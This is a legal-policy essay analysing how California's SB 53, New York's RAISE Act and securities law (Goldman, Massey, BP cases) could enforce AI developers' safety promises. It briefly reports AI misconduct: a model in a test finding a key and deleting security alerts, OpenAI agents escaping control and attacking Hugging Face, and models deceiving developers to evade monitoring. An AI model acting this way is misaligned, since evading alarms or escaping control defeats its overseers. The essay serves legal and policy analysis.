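The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the bill's duties fall on large frontier developers.

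The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control. SB 53 therefore doesn't cover a false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers.

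The computing threshold may also exclude some very capable models. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that the figure includes later training. One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer. But the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, so a false statement about a smaller model may fall outside the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model.

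### The duties and the bans

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. Before or when it releases a frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

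The law bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Neither ban applies if the statement was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions, so a sincere statement is still banned if it was unreasonable.

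Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a start-up with $400 million in revenue that lied about its bioweapons tests would break the law but face no penalty under it.

### What the state no longer has to prove

The table compares SB 53 with an ordinary deception claim. Some of the differences matter less than they seem, because a state attorney general can already sue under the UCL without showing a purchase or an injury.

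| Element | Ordinary deception claim | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers as the audience | The statement must be likely to mislead consumers | Not required |
| Purchase or reliance | Private plaintiffs usually need one | Not required |
| Injury | Private plaintiffs need one | Not required |
| Materiality | The statement must matter to a consumer's decision | Required, but the law does not say to whom the statement must matter |
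| Insincerity, if the company broke a promise | Usually required | Not required if the promise is in the framework |
| Honest mistake | Usually no defence against the state | A defence to a false statement if the mistake was reasonable |

Few consumers read safety frameworks, which makes it hard to show under consumer protection law that a false statement in one was material. SB 53 removes this obstacle, because the attorney general could presumably show that the statement was material to someone who assesses catastrophic risk, such as a state official, instead of to a person choosing a chatbot.

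The row on insincerity shows a bigger change. SB 53 penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", regardless of what it intended or has said since. The good-faith exception does not apply to this violation because it covers only statements.

Proving a violation may still depend on insiders. SB 53 protects employees who report one to the attorney general, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

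SB 53 may also be easier to challenge under the First Amendment, because its bans are not limited to advertising. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, holding that false statements do not automatically lose constitutional protection. A developer could therefore argue, as Nike did, that it was contributing to a public debate. The good-faith exception, which the California State Assembly lists among the bill's late amendments, makes the bans easier to defend but does not fully answer that argument. Developers could also object to the duty to publish a framework. xAI has already sued over another California law, which requires developers to summarise their training data, arguing that it forces them to speak and to reveal trade secrets (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency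 Law (AB2013)*).

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's framework sorts models by how dangerous their abilities could be. A model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards against misalignment for such models, so that they do not deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first release OpenAI treated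 as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before releasing it.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

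The evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report in question, states that the model's results on simulated networks suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". The model completed 80% of those hacking scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. In one, it set off alarms, found a stray key in a log, and used the key to delete the alerts. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the company's tests of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Even improved autonomy may not be enough to require the safeguards.

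OpenAI's weakest point is that it treated the two abilities differently. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. For autonomy, it admitted that it had no definitive test, but concluded from substitute tests and its own experts' judgment that the model fell short. If the framework requires the same caution for both, the Midas Project has a strong case.

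A judge would first have to decide what the framework meant. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but no court seems to have decided whether to read a safety framework that way. OpenAI could argue that a state should not penalize a company for breaking an unclear rule. OpenAI's belief in its own reading would not excuse a breach, though it might reduce the penalty. The state could punish OpenAI's public statement that it was "confident in our compliance" only if OpenAI made it in bad faith or without reasonable grounds, so its belief matters more there.

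The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Ten months later, it does not appear to have brought any SB 53 cases. Its November lawsuit over OpenAI's internal testing relies on older laws.

### The July attack and the reporting gap

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July led to a second allegation. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. Calvin said the framework requires certain safeguards at that level before development can continue. If he is right, OpenAI may have broken its framework by continuing development without those safeguards, even though it had not released the models.

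SB 53's reporting rules are a poorer fit. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovery, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

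In August, with only days left in the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. OpenAI had opposed SB 53's stricter predecessor, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and supported SB 53 only after he signed it.

### Developers write their own rules

SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches each of ten subjects, but sets no minimum standard for most of them. Johnston summarised the obligation as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The law gives lawyers a reason to make frameworks vaguer, because a promise to run a specific test before every release is much easier to break than a promise to "consider appropriate testing".

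Developers can also change their frameworks without anyone's permission, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The wording seems to let a developer weaken a rule on the day it releases a model and justify the change four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that a developer must comply with the framework it has published. Either way, a false justification could break the law.

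### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic separates its legal obligations from its voluntary ones. On its Transparency Hub, it describes the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, as its framework for SB 53 and other regulations. It says its older Responsible Scaling Policy "remains our voluntary safety policy" and can go further than the law requires. The table shows how this separation probably works, assuming the model is a frontier model and the test concerns catastrophic risk.

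| What Anthropic does | Breach of the duty to comply? | False statement under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a test that the Compliance Framework requires | Yes | Only if it says or implies that it ran the test |
| Skips a test that only the voluntary policy requires, and says so | Probably not | No |
| Skips a test that only the voluntary policy requires, but says it ran it | Probably not | Yes, unless it had reasonable grounds to believe this |
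| Openly weakens the voluntary policy | No | No |
| Openly weakens the Compliance Framework | No, if it publishes the change and its reasons in time | No, if the reasons are true |

The separation mostly protects Anthropic when it openly breaks or drops a voluntary promise, as it did with its pause pledge in February. It protects Anthropic much less if the company lies, because even if the ban on false compliance claims covers only the Compliance Framework, the broader ban covers any false statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it appears.

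The attorney general could also challenge the separation between the voluntary policy and the SB 53 framework. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the voluntary policy seems to fit that description. Anthropic would answer that the law requires one framework and that it has clearly identified which one. This is probably the better reading, and it is also more practical, because developers would have a reason to stop publishing voluntary policies if every one became binding.

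Some risks may therefore be covered only by voluntary policies. Anthropic's voluntary policy sets thresholds for automated AI research, for example, but its Compliance Framework does not list automated AI research among the risks it assesses.

### How much a violation could cost

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer, and it is trivial for the biggest developers. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion, or $1 million roughly every 40 minutes. Late amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, which would still have been less than seven hours of OpenAI's revenue.

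SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If one release breaks five separate promises in a framework, the maximum penalty might be $5 million rather than $1 million. If a court counted each reader as a $2,500 violation of the UCL, a false statement read by more than 400 Californians could bring a larger penalty than a single violation of SB 53. The attorney general can use both laws, because SB 53's duties are "cumulative" with those in other laws. That clause also makes it harder for a developer to argue, as Nestlé successfully did about its cat food, that a disclosure statute limits what it has to tell consumers.

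SB 53's penalty clause does not mention injunctions. The attorney general would probably use the ban on unlawful practices in California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) to seek an order making a developer run the tests it promised. Private plaintiffs who had lost money might also sue under that ban. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), California's Supreme Court let customers base a UCL claim on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under that law directly. A developer would reply that SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general, but the text reserves only the civil penalty for that office.

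### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would also have covered more incidents. A spokesman for the bill's author told the San Francisco Public Press that developers might have to report events "that haven't yet led to harm".

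Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended version largely follows SB 53. It applies to large developers, requires them to publish and follow a safety framework, and lets the state attorney general sue over false statements. It is stricter in a few respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's 15 days, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the maximum penalty for repeat violations is $3 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

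A developer that publishes one false statement about its framework could then face penalties in both California and New York. Similar laws may also be easier to defend politically, because companies have less reason to complain about conflicting rules. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that coordination between the two states could strengthen both laws against federal attempts to override them.

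### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can displace state AI laws, but it has not yet done so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump's executive order that December directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force must persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. It could base one such argument on the FTC's proposed accuracy statement, but that statement is aimed at laws that change models' outputs, which SB 53 does not do.

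In August 2026, The Next Web described Congress as deadlocked and the administration as still trying to stop states from acting alone. No federal statute appears to have overridden SB 53 since, and no court appears to have blocked it. OpenAI wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and expects a chance to pass one in early 2027, when a new Congress arrives. In the meantime, it supports compatible state laws that could become a national standard, a strategy it calls "reverse federalism".

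SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California can let developers meet an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents instead of its own. A federal law that overrode SB 53 without replacing it would remove developers' duty to follow their published frameworks. General consumer protection law would be more likely to survive, since versions of the 2025 moratorium exempted laws that apply to all businesses. California could still sue a developer for lying to consumers about its safety tests, but it would again have to show that the lie mattered to them.

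## Goldman Sachs's ethics statements and the limits of investor suits

Securities law should be better than consumer law at enforcing safety pledges, because investors are more likely than a chatbot's users to care about a skipped bioweapons test. But investor suits also have limits, and Goldman Sachs shareholders faced most of them in a thirteen-year case.

### What an investor has to prove

A private plaintiff suing under Rule 10b-5 must prove six things: a material misstatement or misleading omission, scienter, a connection with the purchase or sale of a security, reliance, an economic loss, and that the misstatement caused the loss.

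Only people who bought or sold the security can sue. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), a retailer alleged that a company had made its prospectus deliberately gloomy to discourage the retailer from buying shares. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, partly because anyone could say afterwards that they would have bought. The same rule excludes shareholders who kept their shares because of a false reassurance and members of the public who never owned any.

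An investor also needs a statement to challenge. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the rule's ban on misleading statements. A developer therefore faces much less risk of an investor suit if it says nothing about its safety tests than if it describes them misleadingly.

Congress made these suits harder in 1995 by introducing what Open Casebook calls "very strict pleading requirements". An investor must set out facts that strongly suggest scienter before she can demand the company's internal documents. In 2005, the Supreme Court ruled that paying an inflated price is not in itself a loss. The investor normally has to show that the price fell as the truth came out, so a lie about safety testing that never comes to light gives her no claim.

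### Materiality and the market price

The U.S. Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). An omitted fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have thought it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The Court applied this definition to Rule 10b-5 in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had denied three times that it was discussing a merger. It then accepted an offer of $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold earlier sued.

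The Court rejected Basic's argument that merger talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on price and structure. The importance of an uncertain event depends on both how likely it is and how large its effects would be, so even an unlikely merger can be material.

This approach suits AI risks fairly well. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion hides a flaw that has a 2% chance of causing an accident that would halve its value. The expected cost is $1 billion, or 1% of the company, which many investors would want to know about. But the calculation counts only losses in the company's value. An accident that killed a million people could cost shareholders no more than they had invested, so a fact may matter far less to them than to everyone else.

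*Basic* also solved a practical problem for class actions. Most shareholders never read the statement they are suing over, and a court could not question each of them about it. The Court therefore let them presume reliance. The price of a widely traded share reflects public information, including false information, so anyone who pays that price relies indirectly on that information. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that its statement did not affect the price. *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (Roberts, 2014) reaffirmed the presumption but let companies try to rebut it before a judge certifies the class, which allows the investors to sue as a group. If the judge refuses to certify it, few small shareholders can afford to continue alone.

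The presumption of reliance requires an efficient public market, so investors in a private AI developer would each have to prove that they relied on its safety claims. That may be easier than it sounds, because a private developer tends to have a few large investors, who often put their questions in writing before they invest.

### What Goldman said and how its shares fell

Goldman told shareholders that "integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business" and that its clients' interests "always come first". In its annual SEC filings, it also said that it had "extensive procedures and controls" designed to identify and address conflicts of interest. This statement was in a section on business risks, where Goldman also warned that dealing with conflicts was difficult.

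On 16 April 2010, the SEC sued Goldman over Abacus, an investment whose value depended on risky American mortgages. Goldman stated in its marketing materials that the firm ACA Management had selected the portfolio. It did not disclose that the hedge fund Paulson & Co. had helped choose the portfolio and was betting that it would fail. Goldman's shares fell 12.79%, from $184.27 to $160.70. They fell another 9.39% after a report of a criminal investigation, and 4.52% in June after news that the SEC was looking into a second deal. Shareholders who had bought between February 2007 and June 2010 claimed losses of more than $13 billion.

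Goldman settled the SEC's case that July for $550 million, including $250 million for investors harmed by the Abacus deal. According to the SEC's *Goldman, Sachs & Co. and Fabrice Tourre* (2010), the bank acknowledged that it had been "a mistake" to name ACA without disclosing Paulson's role. The SEC had a specific sentence Goldman had used to sell a particular investment, while the shareholders had only general statements about the whole bank.

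In 2012, Judge Paul Crotty nevertheless rejected Goldman's first attempt to have the claims over those statements dismissed. He ruled that the statements were not so obviously unimportant that he could dismiss the claims without hearing evidence. He remarked that if a bank's assurances of honesty were mere puffery, the financial world might be in more trouble than people realised.

The shareholders could not show that Goldman's statements had raised the share price, which had not moved noticeably when the bank made them. They argued instead that the statements had kept an inflated price from falling, a theory that lawyers call inflation maintenance. The theory makes economic sense because a company that repeats the same lie every year may not raise its share price each time, but the price could drop if it told the truth. Under this theory, investors normally measure how much the lie had been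 adding to the price by how far the price falls when the truth comes out.

### The mismatch between the statement and the bad news

Crotty certified the class in 2015 and again in 2018, and Goldman's appeals reached the Supreme Court in 2021. By then, both sides accepted that a statement's generality could be evidence about its effect on the stock price. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote the Court's opinion, which told judges to consider that evidence before certifying a class, even though it is also relevant to materiality, which they must decide later. As SCOTUSblog reported, Barrett wrote that the usual inference from the price fall "starts to break down" when a general statement precedes specific bad news. Her example was a company that says "we have faith in our business model" and later misses its earnings target.

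The shareholders won a smaller point. The Court held that the company must prove its statement did not affect the stock price, rather than investors having to prove that it did. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito disagreed with that part, according to the list of opinions in Willamette Law Online's *Goldman Sachs Group, Inc. v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021).

Suppose an AI developer's shares fall from $100 to $88 after a newspaper reveals that the company released its latest model without any outside testing for bioweapons risks. The generality of an earlier statement matters because, to measure the statement's effect on the price, a court has to estimate what the price would have been if the company had told the truth in equally general terms.

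| What the developer had said | An equally general truth | Likely price after that truth | Inflation per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An outside firm tested this model for bioweapons risks" | "No outside firm tested this model for bioweapons risks" | $88 | $12 |
| "We are committed to safety" | "We are not always as careful as we should be" | $99 | $1 |

If the class had bought 50 million shares, its maximum damages would be $600 million in the first case and $50 million in the second. If the general admission would have left the price at $100, the developer would have rebutted the presumption of reliance, and there would probably be no class action.

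After the Supreme Court sent the case back, Crotty certified the class for a third time. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed him in *Ark. Tchr. Ret. Sys. v. Goldman Sachs Grp., Inc* (2023). Crotty had imagined Goldman disclosing the full details of its misconduct and concluded that the price would have fallen. The appeals court thought he should have imagined a truthful statement as general as the original. In the example above, Crotty's approach would produce $12 of inflation in both rows.

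Goldman also had evidence that investors had ignored its statements. Its expert reviewed 880 analyst reports and found that none mentioned the sentence about conflicts. Some analysts praised the way Goldman handled conflicts, but they seemed to have formed that view from other sources, including a conversation with an executive. The court thought the praise showed that investors cared about the subject, not that they relied on the statements in Goldman's filings.

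The court's example was a carmaker whose statements are much like those an AI company might make. If the carmaker says that its best-selling model passed every safety test, news of failed crash tests directly contradicts that claim. But if it says only that it has an elaborate testing protocol and strives to make every vehicle roadworthy, the same news does not show that the protocol never existed.

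Still, the result depends heavily on how a judge words the general truth. A judge could write "we do not always manage conflicts perfectly", which would surprise nobody, or "our procedures for managing conflicts do not work", which might have alarmed Goldman's investors. The analysts' silence is also ambiguous. They may have ignored the sentence because every bank had one like it, but they might have noticed if Goldman had removed it.

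Judge Richard Sullivan agreed with the result but for a simpler reason. Goldman's shares had not fallen significantly on 36 earlier dates when the press reported on its conflicts, which suggested to him that investors were later reacting to the government's enforcement actions and not to the conflicts. The other two judges accepted Crotty's view that a detailed SEC complaint was more credible than newspaper reports that Goldman had denied. An AI developer could make Sullivan's argument if the press had reported on its weak safeguards for months before a regulator sued.

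The shareholders then agreed to drop the case, according to Faruqi & Faruqi's *Second Circuit Decertifies Class in Goldman Ending 13 Year Saga* (2024). Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), the law firm that represented Goldman, called the decision a "roadmap" for defending "event-driven" suits. In these suits, investors search a company's past statements after a disaster, such as the accidents at Massey Energy and BP, for a reassurance that now looks false. A serious AI incident would probably prompt the same kind of search. The Supreme Court's ruling binds federal courts in California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters, but the Second Circuit's ruling does not.

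### Why judges dismiss vague statements as puffery

Judges dismiss many statements like Goldman's as puffery at the start of a case, before any argument about price, partly because the statements are vague. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp*, Cabranes (2019) described a shareholders' suit against the health insurer Cigna as an attempt "to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud". Cigna had said that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the law, and its code of ethics stressed the importance of integrity. The regulator for Medicare, the public health programme for older Americans, sent Cigna more than 75 notices of violations in under two years, then stopped it enrolling new Medicare customers. The Second Circuit called the code "a textbook example" of puffery. It also thought Cigna's statements about compliance were too general to rely on, especially since Cigna had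 warned that the rules were complex and changing.

Courts also point out that almost every company makes the same claims. In a 2009 case against JP Morgan, shareholders complained that the bank had called its risk management "highly disciplined" despite its part in the Enron scandal. The Second Circuit reasoned that investors don't take such statements seriously when nearly every bank makes them. Courts could reason the same way about statements from AI developers, most of which say they are committed to safety.

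A third reason these suits can fail is that a company's ethics statements may be aspirational, which helped Hewlett-Packard in 2017. The company had promoted its ethics code after a scandal in which investigators spied on directors and journalists. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had submitted false expense reports to hide his relationship with a contractor. Shareholders argued that the code had misled them. The Ninth Circuit ruled that an ethics code expresses how a company wants its staff to behave and does not promise that they always will. According to Benesch, the court worried that the shareholders' approach could turn every breach of an ethics code into securities fraud. The court also held that Hewlett-Packard had no duty to disclose Hurd's conduct, because it had not suggested that nobody would break the code.

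### Compliance claims that survived

*Statements About Corporate Legal and Regulatory Compliance Can Constitute Securities Fraud*, an article by the plaintiffs' firm Pomerantz, argues that *Singh* did not close off these claims. The best support for that view is a case that the *Singh* court distinguished. The Chinese solar panel maker JinkoSolar had told investors that it had installed pollution equipment and that its environmental teams were "on duty 24 hours". Investors alleged that it already had serious pollution problems. In 2014, the Second Circuit let the suit proceed because a reader of such a confident and detailed description would expect the equipment and teams to be preventing substantial pollution.

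A promise that something is "safe" can be specific enough to support an investor suit if it names the danger, because it is then much easier to disprove. Barclays told investors that one of its trading platforms was "safe from" aggressive high-speed traders and that it monitored them and removed those who broke the rules. New York's attorney general alleged that the protections did not exist and that Barclays favoured the high-speed traders. In 2017, the Second Circuit upheld a class action over these claims. In the Goldman case, the same court described the match between Barclays' statements and the attorney general's complaint as unusually close.

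Some judges have allowed claims based on ethics codes. Signet, a jewellery company, said in its code that it made employment decisions solely on merit, but women who worked there alleged that managers demanded sex in return for promotions. Judge Colleen McMahon let shareholders sue over the code in 2018 and stood by her decision after *Singh*. Signet settled for $240 million, although the case also concerned its lending to customers. In a case against the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, Judge Jed Rakoff gave weight to the fact that the company had repeated its ethical assurances to calm investors. An AI developer would risk a similar claim if it responded to news of an escaped agent by repeating that its systems were secure.

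### What critics say about puffery

Academic critics argue that judges are guessing at what investors care about. Jennifer O'Hare, a law professor, complained in 1998 that courts had borrowed the idea of puffery from disputes over sales talk, where buyers expect exaggeration, and applied it to executives, whose statements investors have good reason to trust. Peter Huang argued in 2005 that even empty optimism can affect investors by changing their mood. In 2008, Stefan Padfield reported a survey in which many people said that the kinds of statements judges had dismissed as puffery were important to them.

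Padfield's survey usefully challenges judges' confidence, but people may say that an assurance matters without ever having acted on one. Market evidence is more awkward for both sides. Tim Loughran, Bill McDonald and Hayong Yun studied American companies' annual reports from 1994 to 2006 and found that companies using more ethics-related words were more likely to face class actions and had worse corporate governance. Investors therefore seem able to learn something from a company's talk of ethics, though not what the company intended. A sensible investor might discount such talk, roughly as judges assume she does.

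A stronger criticism is that judges often decide a statement is puffery before the plaintiffs have seen any internal documents, so it may never come out whether executives thought investors would rely on it. An email in which a finance director asks for a safety assurance because a large investor is nervous would be better evidence of materiality than a judge's intuition. Materiality usually depends on the facts, as *Basic* emphasised, which is an argument for dismissing only the emptiest statements at the start of a case.

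### Opinions and predictions

Developers often begin their safety claims with "we believe". *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) shows how far this wording protects them. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued, alleging that Omnicare had taken kickbacks from drug companies. The Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, as BrokeAndBroker's *BREAKING NEWS Supreme Court Vacates / Remands Omnicare Registration Statement Case* (2015) sets out.

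An opinion can still lead to liability if the speaker does not hold it, or if it contains a false fact. It can also mislead if the speaker leaves out how they reached it. Investors reading a formal filing expect a company that says it believes it is obeying the law to have made a serious inquiry, such as consulting a lawyer. But they do not expect everyone inside the company to agree. In the Court's example, a company would not have to disclose a junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues did not share them.

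Suppose a developer writes, "We believe our safeguards against bioweapons misuse are effective." The sentence would probably be misleading if nobody had tested the safeguards, but probably not if one engineer had doubts after a thorough test. The hard case would be a developer whose head of safety disagreed with the other executives, because her expertise would make her objection matter much more than that of the junior lawyer in *Omnicare*'s example. *Omnicare* concerned Section 11, but lower courts have also used its approach in Rule 10b-5 cases.

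The 1995 law gives predictions and plans extra protection. A listed company is not liable to private investors for a forward-looking statement if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Without adequate warnings, investors must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false, so recklessness is not enough. A promise to pause development if a model becomes too dangerous would probably qualify, because the law covers management's plans for future operations. The protection does not apply to private companies, initial public offerings or SEC enforcement actions.

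Some courts read the law as protecting a prediction that comes with meaningful warnings, even if the speaker knew the prediction was false. A listed developer might therefore escape a private suit over an insincere promise that would be fraudulent under the rule from *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*. But in *In re Harman* (2015), the D.C. Circuit held that a warning is not meaningful if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. A developer that had privately abandoned its pause promise could hardly rely on a warning that it "may" revise its policies. The law also doesn't protect statements about the present, so in "we test every model and will continue to do so", only the promise to continue could be protected.

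### One safety sentence at three levels of detail

The table gives different versions of one safety claim that a publicly traded AI developer might make. In each case, investors later learn that the company released its newest model without checking whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, and the share price falls.

| Sentence | Closest precedents | Likely result under Rule 10b-5 |
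|---|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." | Goldman's statement on integrity; Cigna's ethics code | Dismissed as puffery |
| "We have extensive procedures for testing our models before release." | Goldman's statement on conflicts; Cigna's "policies and procedures" | Might survive a motion to dismiss, but the class would probably fail for lack of an effect on the price |
| "Before we released our newest model, an outside firm spent six weeks testing whether it could help make biological weapons." | JinkoSolar's environmental teams; Barclays' trading platform | Likely to proceed if investors can plead scienter |

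Investors could have a stronger claim over the middle sentence if the developer had no testing procedures at all, because that fact would contradict the sentence at the same level of detail. If the procedures existed and staff ignored them once, the sentence would still be literally true, so investors would have to argue that "extensive procedures" implied that staff normally followed them.

The meaning of the third sentence is hard to dispute, but investors could still lose. The executive who approved it may have believed a mistaken report from the testing team, which would be carelessness rather than scienter. The share price may also have fallen for several reasons. If news of the missing test came out alongside news of a cyberattack by the same model, the developer would attribute most of the fall to the attack.

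These rules give a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer the first sentence, although the third would be far more useful to investors. SB 53 limits such generalities by requiring risk summaries. If a developer is publicly traded, investors can cite a false summary as the specific statement that Goldman's shareholders lacked.

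## Safety assurances before accidents at Massey Energy, BP and Cruise

Investors have had more success in court than Goldman's shareholders when a company backed its reassurances with figures or a named safety programme and an accident then cast doubt on them. Massey Energy, a coal company, had published falling injury rates before an explosion killed 29 of its miners in April 2010. BP had reported steady progress on safety before its Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which began two weeks after the Massey explosion. Investors also sued General Motors (GM) and its driverless-car unit, Cruise, over the companies' statements before and after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023.

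### Massey's injury rates

Massey had been trying to repair its reputation since a fire at another of its mines killed two men in 2006. In the investors' suit, *Commonwealth of Massachusetts Pension Reserves Investment Trust v. Massey Energy Company*, federal judge Berger (2012) quoted the formula for success in Massey's 2007 annual report: "S-1 + P-2 + M-3 = shareholder value", meaning safety first, production second and measurement third. The chief executive, Don Blankenship, told investors that the company's safety programmes "far exceed the law".

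To support its safety assurances, Massey cited its rate of injuries that caused a miner to miss at least one day of normal work. It counted these injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly what 100 full-time miners work in a year. In September 2010, Massey admitted that the rates it had published were too low.

| Year | Published rate | Corrected rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2.05 | 2.63 | 28% |
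| 2008 | 1.93 | 2.52 | 30% |
| 2009 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 40% |

Even the corrected rate fell each year, but by 11% in total instead of 19%.

Massey blamed lapses in its reporting procedures. But a miner told Congress that the company would pay injured workers to "sit in the bathhouse or stay home" so that they would not fill out the paperwork. Others said Massey moved injured miners to lighter duties to avoid reporting their injuries, although the official definition also counted injuries that led to days of restricted work. Blankenship's pay depended partly on the injury rate.

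Guards at Upper Big Branch, the Massey mine that exploded, warned managers whenever a safety inspector arrived. The federal mine regulator later found that managers had kept two sets of inspection books, an accurate one for themselves and a sanitised one for inspectors, according to Insurance Journal (2012). Massey had told investors that violations happened "from time to time", but in 2009 the regulator issued more than 500 citations at the mine and shut down parts of it 54 times.

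In March 2012, Berger refused to dismiss the suit. The claim over Massey's reported injury rates was easy to sustain because the company had already admitted the rates were wrong. Berger also let investors sue over statements that safety was the company's first priority, which many judges would have dismissed as puffery. She reasoned that Massey's record could show whether the statements were true, and that the company had given investors a reason to care about them by linking safety to profit.

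Massey argued that anyone could have looked up its violations on the regulator's website. This defence can work if the truth reached investors as forcefully as the false impression did, but Berger could not decide whether it had without hearing evidence. Investors also could not have learned of the warnings about inspectors from the website. An AI developer might raise the same defence if it had disclosed a weakness in a technical report while reassuring investors elsewhere.

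The case settled for $265 million with no admission of wrongdoing, Coal Age (2014) reported. The investors had claimed losses of more than $1.2 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alpha Natural Resources Settlement Wins Court Approval* (2014), so they recovered about 22% of that before legal fees. In 2015, a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to break mine safety rules but acquitted him of lying to investors and the SEC. Prosecutors had to prove those charges beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than investors must meet in a civil suit.

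### BP's progress reports

In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, recommended safety reforms in January 2007. BP accepted them and began introducing a company-wide safety programme called the Operating Management System (OMS). In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 workers, and the well leaked for 87 days.

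In February 2012, the U.S. District Court in Houston ruled on 46 groups of statements by BP and its executives. The table shows some of the rulings.

| Statement | Investors' evidence against it | Ruling in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety was BP's "number one priority" | BP expanded deepwater drilling without adequate safety procedures | Too vague |
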